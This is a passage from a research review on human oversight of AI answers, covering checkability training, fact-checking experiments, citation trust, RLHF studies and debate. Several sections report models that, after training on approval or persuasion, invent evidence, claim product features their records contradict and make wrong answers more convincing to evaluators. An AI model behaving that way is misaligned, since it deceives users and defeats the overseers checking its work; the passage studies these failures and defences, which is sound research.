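Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well legibility carried over from the small verifier to people, but it did so only for some sizes of verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution turned people's ages into sums of money. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover wrote accurate but illegible solutions. The researchers suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They add that poor settings could also explain these failures. It isn't obvious which size of model best matches a hurried person, so the results still need to be checked with people.

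Text that helps a small model can be hard for a person to read. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning came third of 12 for transfer utility. But in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people how well they had understood a model's reasoning. R1's raw text averaged 3.46, compared with 4.56 for step-by-step reasoning generated by an algorithm and certain to be correct. Summaries and later explanations of R1's reasoning also scored higher than the raw text. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes the same design, with 25 people for each kind of text.

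These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the text, not whether they could spot an error, and they compare R1's reasoning with tidier text, not with other models' reasoning. Still, *Position* (2025), which summarises this research, reports that R1's long, meandering reasoning was better than the other kinds of text for training a smaller model but the least comprehensible to people. A small model can process thousands of words of repetition and false starts. If a longer text gives it more chances to find the information it needs, training against such a model could favour solutions that a person could not finish reading in 45 seconds.

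### Questions that need facts or judgement

Grade-school mathematics suits this method unusually well, because a checker can redo every step using only the problem and some arithmetic. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether transfer utility also predicts how well small models can spot errors in other subjects. They had small models judge whether a piece of reasoning had led to the right answer. Some wrong answers were the larger models' own, and others came from errors the researchers had inserted. The table gives the small models' F1 scores for detecting errors in competition mathematics.

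| Model that wrote the reasoning | Transfer rank | Inserted errors | Its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The comparison is less reliable for the models' own errors because the models failed on problems of different difficulty, but the pattern across the 12 models was strong for both kinds of error. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, the small models raised fewer false alarms when transfer utility was higher, but they didn't catch more errors.

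With graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for the length of the reasoning. They think this is because checking such answers takes facts that a small model doesn't know and can't work out from the reasoning. A lay reader has the same problem with medical advice, since she can't learn how often aspirin causes serious bleeding from clear reasoning alone. She needs a source for that. Other researchers reward models for citations, which addresses a different part of the problem than checkability training does.

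Checkability training is also hard to apply to questions without a definite answer, because it needs an answer key to label the verifier's examples and to decide which prover to reward. An expert panel agrees on whether a woman of 67 should start taking aspirin, but there may be no agreed answer on whether she should retire this year. Without one, nobody can tell which prover is the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on a wide range of questions with known answers would also write legibly about other questions, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

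One of their experiments suggests what could go wrong without an answer key. They rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. In each round, they trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. This generally took longer in later rounds, as the verifier learned from the prover's earlier solutions, but the verifier was still trained with the answer key. In the same small pilot that tested the sneaky prover, people became no better at judging this prover's solutions.

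## How non-experts judge answers when they are shown evidence

The contractors who checked OpenAI's arithmetic solutions could do so without looking anything up, but most questions that people ask a model depend on outside facts. Researchers test whether evidence helps people judge answers to such questions by showing it to some people but not others and comparing how often each group is right.

Average accuracy can mislead in such experiments. If a model is right 90% of the time, people who accept everything it says will also score 90% without judging anything. Researchers learn more by separating the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. People over-rely on the model if they do worse with its wrong answers than they would alone, and they under-rely on it if they answer incorrectly when it is right.

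### One checker, ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. They took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the truth about each sentence. Their automatic checker, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence for and against them, quotes the most relevant passages, explains what these show and gives a verdict.

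The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the majority verdict of the correctly formatted runs. They measured the checker's confidence as the share of those runs that produced the majority verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 correctly formatted runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be about 61%.

The checker judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. A majority vote of people working without help was correct on 71.3% of those 280. Human judgement was therefore most useful on these sentences, and the researchers asked whether the checker's output could improve it.

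They recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people. Everyone could search the web. One group had no other help, and the rest saw parts of the checker's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. Suppose the sentence said that people over 60 should not start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. One group would see the checker's searches and their results. Another would also see the quotations it had selected, such as the Task Force's "Do not initiate" line. Other groups would see its explanation, its verdict, its confidence or some combination of these. The "debate" group saw two full outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was inaccurate.

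The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above with explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

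The paper gives two figures for raters without help. A chart caption has 69.3%, but an appendix has 67.3%, and only the lower figure fits the split results. Since the checker was right about 60.5% of these sentences, the two halves combine as follows:

- without help: 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4%
- with quotations: 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3%

The quotations therefore added about six points, not four.

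The same arithmetic gives the 45% in the table. Raters who saw the explanation and verdict scored 86% when the checker was right and 69.8% overall, so they must have scored about 45% when it was wrong, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without an explanation. When raters saw only the verdict, they were less accurate on the checker's errors than without help, but the difference could have been due to chance.

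Quotations were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the checker was right without reducing it when the checker was wrong. This does not show that people can resist bad evidence, because Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, and a checker can find a good quotation and then misinterpret it. They acknowledge that some of the evidence behind wrong verdicts may have been sound. The overall gain from quotations is also uncertain, because the study compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the p-value of 0.023 for quotations would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

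The debate display didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the checker was right. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so raters may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained the checker to argue for both sides, which makes this a weak test of debate.

### When a verdict is worth showing

The best display depends on how often the checker is right. The table below shows projected results for other levels of accuracy, assuming people would respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did on the 280 sentences.

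| Checker's accuracy | People with quotations | People with quotations, explanation and verdict | Checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 75% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 90% |

People do better when they see an accurate checker's verdict, but the checker alone does better still. On these assumptions, showing people the verdict is the best of the three options only when the checker's accuracy is between about 74% and 76%. The assumptions are rough, since people would probably find errors more easily in simpler sentences. But the result explains why Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences on which the checker was unsure.

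The combined system uses the checker's verdict when the checker's confidence is above 62% and a majority vote of people otherwise. This sends about one sentence in seven to people. The checker alone judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly. The combined system judged 89.3% correctly when the people had no help, and 91.3% when they saw search results and quotations.

Practice may explain part of the last two points of that gain. To get enough votes per sentence, the researchers opened the quotation experiment to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that this experience may have raised its results. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the results, so the system might do slightly worse on new ones.

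### What changed as raters improved

In a later wave of experiments, with an average of 471 people in each, raters without help judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Many of them had done this kind of work before, so practice probably accounts for much of the improvement, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, about four points below those without help. The combined system scored 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so nearly all of its advantage over the checker now came from choosing which sentences to give to people.

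A developer who tested the quotations on new raters and then kept using the quotations for a year could therefore be relying on help that no longer works. The experiments don't show what would help experienced raters more. Jain and colleagues suggest an assistant that teaches people to check facts, but they did not test one.

### Earlier evidence that explanations mislead

The DeepMind results agree in part with an older experiment with ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to fool fact-checkers, and half were true. ChatGPT wrote its explanations after reading ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and it judged 78% of the claims correctly.

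| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People were as accurate on average with the explanations as with the paragraphs, and they spent less than half as long reading. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only about a third of the time. They spent about as long on its wrong explanations as on its right ones. Some said an explanation convinced them because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

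The paragraphs added 14 points in the older experiment, while DeepMind's quotations added six. Part of the difference probably arises because DeepMind's raters could search the web even without the checker's help, whereas people in the older experiment who saw no paragraphs had only the claim.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue for both sides. One true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by counting proposed missions as visits and saying that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. Reading both arguments reduced over-reliance, as did reading the paragraphs together with an explanation. In neither case were people more accurate overall than when they read the paragraphs alone.

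### Researching an answer after seeing it

People who use a chatbot normally see its answer before they look at any evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing the answer first affects how well people check it. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language very few people know. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

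In the first study, 192 people gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but these participants did better on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

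People gave 72 correct answers when the model had been wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people found contradictions in its replies or combined useful information from several of them. This strategy might not work on a more capable model that gives consistent answers.

People had much more time in the second study. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They recorded their confidence before reading the answer, after reading it and after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information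 that fits what one already believes. People may have confirmed one correct detail in the answer and taken that as support for its conclusion.

Half of the 106 freelancers also received guidelines from GPT-4, in the form of questions to guide their research. For example, the guidelines for translating "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban directed them to look up the two candidate verbs. People with guidelines answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. Experts thought only about 40% of the guidelines would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better ones might have helped.

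Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answer, while another two scored 50% and 58%. With so few people and such varied scores, the average could be off by eight or nine points either way, so the comparison is too imprecise to establish whether GPT-4's answers helped, harmed or made no difference.

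### Other tasks and other raters

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long stories, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two options.

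Combining people's judgments with the model's using DeepMind's method raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between them could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The model's confidence was of little use in identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

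Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance. The results do show that people failed to catch the model's errors, but they don't show that seeing the suggestions did harm, because people did no worse on those questions than they would have alone.

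The model also broke each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest to people. This helped with stories and factual searches but not with detecting deception. For instance, when the assistant in a conversation gave gardening advice, the model wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People who check each supporting fact can similarly miss the larger problem.

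Experience does not always make people better at judging answers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's suggestions were right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people were wrong when GPT-4 was wrong.

| What people saw | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
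| No suggestion | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict and highlighted words in the tutor's reply | 65% | 79% |

Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect. These percentages rest on only four wrong suggestions per person for each display.

Tutors rejected more of the wrong suggestions than the others did, but also more of the right ones, and they scored lower overall (71.2% against 74.7%). Without suggestions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the tutors' training seems to have made them more sceptical of GPT-4 but no better at this task. DeepMind's raters had better reason to be sceptical of the checker's verdict, because they were already more accurate than the checker on its least confident sentences.

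### Why similar help produces different results

Much of the disagreement between these experiments disappears once we account for the accuracy of the people and the model. The table lists the results from the largest advantage for the model to the largest advantage for people.

| Experiment | Model alone | People alone | People who saw the model's answer | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
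| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 75% | 55% | 71% | +16 |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | 59% | 74% | +15 |
| Xu and colleagues, low confidence | 37.7% | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, non-tutors | 80% | 71.4% | 74.8% | +3.4 |
| Recchia and colleagues, research | 75% | 73% | 74% | +1 |
| Jain and colleagues, first wave | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.8% | +2.5 |
| Jain and colleagues, later wave | 60.5% | 74.1% | 70.0% | −4.1 |

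Simple copying would produce much of this pattern. Let h be a person's accuracy alone and a the model's accuracy. If the person adopts the model's answer in a fraction d of cases, without regard to whether either of them is right, then

change in accuracy = d × (a − h)

Copying a model's answers helps people when the model is better than they are at the task and harms them when it is worse. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 19 points higher than people working alone, and people gained 15 points when they had its help. They would have gained as much by copying ChatGPT about 80% of the time, so a high score with help is weak evidence that people judged the answers for themselves.

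Two rows need another explanation. DeepMind's first raters gained 2.5 points from a checker that was less accurate than they were, perhaps because they also saw its quotations. The people in Xu and colleagues' experiment did slightly better than the model, which had shown them a second possible answer. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people's own knowledge also explains an encouraging result from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. They reanalysed the data for factual questions and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer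 every question the person can.

Spending more time did not prevent over-reliance. It appeared in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where people spent about ten seconds on each decision, and in DeepMind's, where they spent about four minutes. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in wrong answers even with 20 minutes of research.

Financial incentives also did little to reduce over-reliance. DeepMind offered some raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the checker got wrong, but it did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the checker's verdict and reasoning. Later participants in the 20-minute study earned $15 for each correct answer and still became more confident in GPT-4's errors.

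Hiding the verdict looks more promising but is hard to do outside an experiment. The woman who asks about aspirin reads the model's "no" before she reaches the quotation. The same model picked that quotation to support its answer, whereas DeepMind's checker searched for evidence for and against someone else's claim. The benefit of DeepMind's quotations may therefore not carry over to a chatbot that cites sources for its own answers.

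### Citations that people do not check

A citation can make an answer more persuasive even if nobody reads the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten of their own questions and rate how much they trusted the replies. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed the web address when people held the mouse over it.

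Some people saw citations that came from a web search on the finished answer. Others saw citations from searches on other people's questions, which usually had nothing to do with the answer. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They did not trust answers with five citations more than answers with one.

People checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one. Moving the mouse to reveal a citation's address counted as a check, so even fewer people may have opened and read a page.

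People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Since the citation markers looked the same until someone held the mouse over them, this difference presumably came from the few people who checked. Checking was also associated with lower trust in general, but the experiment can't show which caused the other. Some people may have lost trust when they saw an odd address, while others may have checked because they already had doubts.

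Misleading explanations can be just as hard to notice. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with a model's help. Some of the model's explanations were deliberately false. People trusted the false explanations as much as the others when they rated each response separately, and placed them lower only when they ranked several responses side by side. The raters who train models often compare two answers, but ordinary users usually see only one.

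In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, although inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on the wrong ones. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

This does not contradict the experiment with random citations, because Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer without testing whether the trust was deserved. Average trust can rise even if people become better at rejecting wrong answers, as long as most answers are right. But the random citations gave people no reason to believe the answers, so the extra trust they produced was unjustified.

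Whether readers notice a bad citation also depends on the type of error. They could often spot a random address by holding the mouse over the link, but that would not reveal an on-topic page that doesn't support the claim, which was a common error in PwC's audit.

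## When training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Experiments on how people judge answers usually leave the model unchanged, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model, so it can learn to write more of whatever bad arguments raters accept.

### Three quantities that can come apart

Three quantities matter here:

- **Correctness:** whether an answer is right, as careful experts with unlimited time would judge it.
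- **Human approval:** whether a person who checks the answer in practice, usually in a hurry, accepts it.
- **Training reward:** the reward model's score, which imitates human approval.

Training optimizes only the reward model's score. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 60 right. It can answer plainly or add a precise figure attributed to a trial, which is genuine when the answer is right and invented when it is wrong. The raters never look the figures up. They approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the answers are plain. Adding a figure raises those rates to 90% and 70%. The reward model has learned this preference, so it scores plain answers 1 and answers with a figure 2.

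| | Plain answers | Answers with a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average training reward | 1 | 2 |
| Approved by raters | 64 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Correct | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Wrong answers approved | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Reinforcement learning moves the model towards the second column. The reward doubles and approval rises by 18 points, but the model's medical knowledge does not improve.

The reward can also rise when human approval does not. A model may find a trick that works only on the reward model, such as repeating a phrase that raises the score, but people would notice this and the developer could fix it. A trick that also works on people is harder to catch, because developers who read a sample of the answers may be fooled too.

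### The reading experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing when nobody intends it to. Their main task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Panels of three to five people had decided the right answers without a time limit. The researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

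The model, Llama-2-7B, first learned to imitate 531 example answers with arguments, and was then trained against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two chatbots' replies.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They could read the passage but had only three minutes per question. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes, so they had to search the passage for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

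In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Here the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because students in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
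|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more lenient, and ended up less accurate than chance. They also seem to have become less willing to accept right answers. If about half the answers were wrong, the 24-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers would by itself have raised overall approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only 6.

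After training, the model often supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. It had invented evidence before training too, but evaluators had sometimes found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. Now the invented evidence suited the answer better, and the model's arguments were less often self-contradictory. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

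### Whether the model could have answered

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the experiment's code could explain much of the result. They found that the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before showing it to the model in training. GPT-4o rated the shortened passages insufficient to answer about 88% of the questions. When they reran the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

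The reward models did not receive the passage. In their summary of the training data, Wen and colleagues list only the question, the options, the answer and the argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model. A reward model with those inputs has almost no way to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so it can only score how good the argument sounds.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They had to switch to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

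Several things had changed at once, so they also ran the new set-up with the passages cut or withheld as before. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage produced most of the improvement. They report that reward hacking disappeared even in this version, but they define it as rising reward with falling accuracy. Rising reward with flat accuracy could still mislead people, as it did in the original study. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model was on the 28% of questions it still got wrong.

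In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as a deliberate choice. They wanted to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and they noted that common training software also cuts long texts. But their paper had not explained either choice and had described the training as standard practice. They modeled this design on an earlier study whose participants also lacked the full passage, but in that study software marked which quotations were genuine.

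The critique doesn't undermine the finding that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect. The reading experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the model often lacks the information to answer and rewards are assigned without access to the source. That case is plausible because Ding and colleagues found that people seldom check citations, so feedback from ordinary users would carry little information about the sources.

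The programming result may be the more robust of the two. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the result comes from ten students and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

### Later experiments

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that did have the relevant information. An assistant helped shoppers, who could see only the price, choose a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant's records showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or lacked this information. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction.

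| Assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the assistant's records backed about 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. If it had always said yes, they would have backed 33%. Liang and colleagues also asked the assistant about the features in multiple-choice form, and concluded that it had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. They also found more misleading selections of true facts after training.

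The assistant made false claims even when its records contradicted them, so the missing passage can't explain this result. But as in the reading experiment, the people it was trained to satisfy could not check its claims. Satisfaction before a purchase arrives is also a cruder training goal than a rater's judgment that an answer is correct.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) went further in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarding only persuasion apart from a small bonus for using the right format. They gave two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and had them play the prosecutor. A larger Qwen model played a juror who initially put the chance of a conviction at 10% or 50%. The persuasion reward was the rise in that figure after three messages.

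With the more sceptical juror, Qwen3-8B raised the chance of conviction by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. The model also invented more evidence, going from about one false claim per trial to more than six. The juror's belief also tended to shift more when the model used legitimate methods, such as logical argument, but the reward did not favour these methods over invention.

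Unlike Liang and colleagues' assistant, these models also became worse at recognising claims they had made up, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of the false claims may therefore have been mistakes that the training happened to reward. The juror was a model and the prosecutor had to argue for conviction whatever the facts, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would believe a false answer.

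All these experiments used small models. A more capable model would find the right answer more often, so it would have fewer errors to defend, but its wrong answers might be harder to detect.

### Which defences help

Software can keep quotations exact, as it did for GopherCite. In the hypothetical example, suppose that software exposed the false figures and raters then approved only 10% of the wrong answers containing one. Answers with figures would win approval 58% of the time, compared with 64% for plain answers, so inventing figures would no longer increase approval. But in the reading experiment, Wen and colleagues found that real fragments of a passage, chosen to support a wrong answer, caused trouble even for evaluators who tried to check them against the text.

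When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the trained models were correct more often and misled evaluators much less often. This method replaces the reward model with an answer key, so it works only where a key exists. It also didn't improve the explanations. On the reading task, evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Kirchner and colleagues' checkability training is one way to address this problem.

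Three minutes is very little time for a long passage, and Wen and colleagues did not test a longer limit. More time would probably help people who can use it to read the source. Whether it would help people who can't is less clear, because the verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from people who had no time limit but had not seen the whole passage. Extra time also did not prevent over-reliance among Recchia and colleagues' freelancers.

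Wen and colleagues tried to find good judges. For the reading task, they hired 45 people, gave each of them ten practice questions, and dropped ten people, especially those who simply agreed with the model. But 71% of the remaining evaluators made more errors after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. Practice on arguments that a model has learned to make convincing might work better than practice on ordinary errors, though neither study of human judges tested this.

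Wei and colleagues subtracted points whenever an automatic judge found an invented claim, a threat or another forbidden tactic. This cut the use of these tactics by more than half but made the model somewhat less persuasive. The best balance came when they also explained the permitted tactics to the model and first trained it on clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion of the evidence, though distortion matters more for justifications. The same judge was used to set the penalties and measure the improvement, so the true improvement may be smaller.

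Training a model to recognise its own inventions did not stop it from making them. Wei and colleagues raised their models' accuracy at recognising them to nearly 100%, but the models used forbidden tactics about as often as before. Reading a model's internal activity may not help much either. Wen and colleagues tested one such method, which had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own models, whose errors were unintended.

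## Giving the judge the opposing evidence

A model arguing that a healthy woman of 67 should start taking aspirin could quote a page's finding that aspirin lowers the odds of a heart attack and leave out its finding that aspirin increases major bleeding. In a debate, a second model defends the opposite answer using the same page, and it can win by quoting the finding the first model left out.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and most experiments since have compared it with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, defends an answer that may be right or wrong. The judge can question the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

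### One debate, round by round

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Both debaters could read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. There were three rounds, and in each one the debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds.

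One question asked who Teena was and what she did in the first two chapters. In both answers, she was Eddie's friend and neighbour and went on a hike with him. In the right answer, they looked for radioactive material, found none and had lunch. In the wrong one, Eddie taught her all about isotopes on the way.

In the first round, the debater with the right answer quoted a line saying that the pair had "hiked and searched most of the forenoon". Its opponent quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. A judge who had seen only the second argument might well have accepted it. In the next round, the first debater replied that Eddie gave this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope was. The opponent quoted more of Eddie's explanation but nothing that placed it on the hike. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

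Software searches the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The software checks only the wording, so it would verify Eddie's explanation of isotopes. An opponent had to point out that the explanation came from a different scene.

### Why the judge doesn't see the story

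Most adults could answer these questions by reading the story. Hiding it from them makes them non-experts, while the researchers still know the right answer. Using fiction also keeps judges from relying on what they already know. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance in 91% of debates.

The judge in these experiments can't read the hidden story but can understand any sentence that a debater reveals, whereas a lay reader may not understand a medical guideline even when they can read it. The experiments therefore test whether an opponent can expose selective quotation, but they provide much less evidence about whether people can judge a dispute over unfamiliar concepts.

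### Short debates with the text at hand

The first experiments on these stories appeared to show that debate doesn't help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers and choose up to three short supporting extracts for each. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the passage. Some workers saw only the passage, some also saw the extracts for both answers, and some saw the passage, the extracts and the arguments.

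The researchers reported accuracy for three groups of questions, each with a different method of selecting the wrong answer. The extracts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Then adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which the researchers interpreted as no clear effect.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges answered correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with extracts alone. The difference was not significant.

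In the follow-up, the people who saw no arguments still had extracts chosen by both sides, so the results suggest that arguments add little once people have the opposing evidence. The first experiment suggests that the evidence itself helps. DeepMind's raters also gained more from quotations than from explanations.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the text. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge decided when to stop and received the score

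score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

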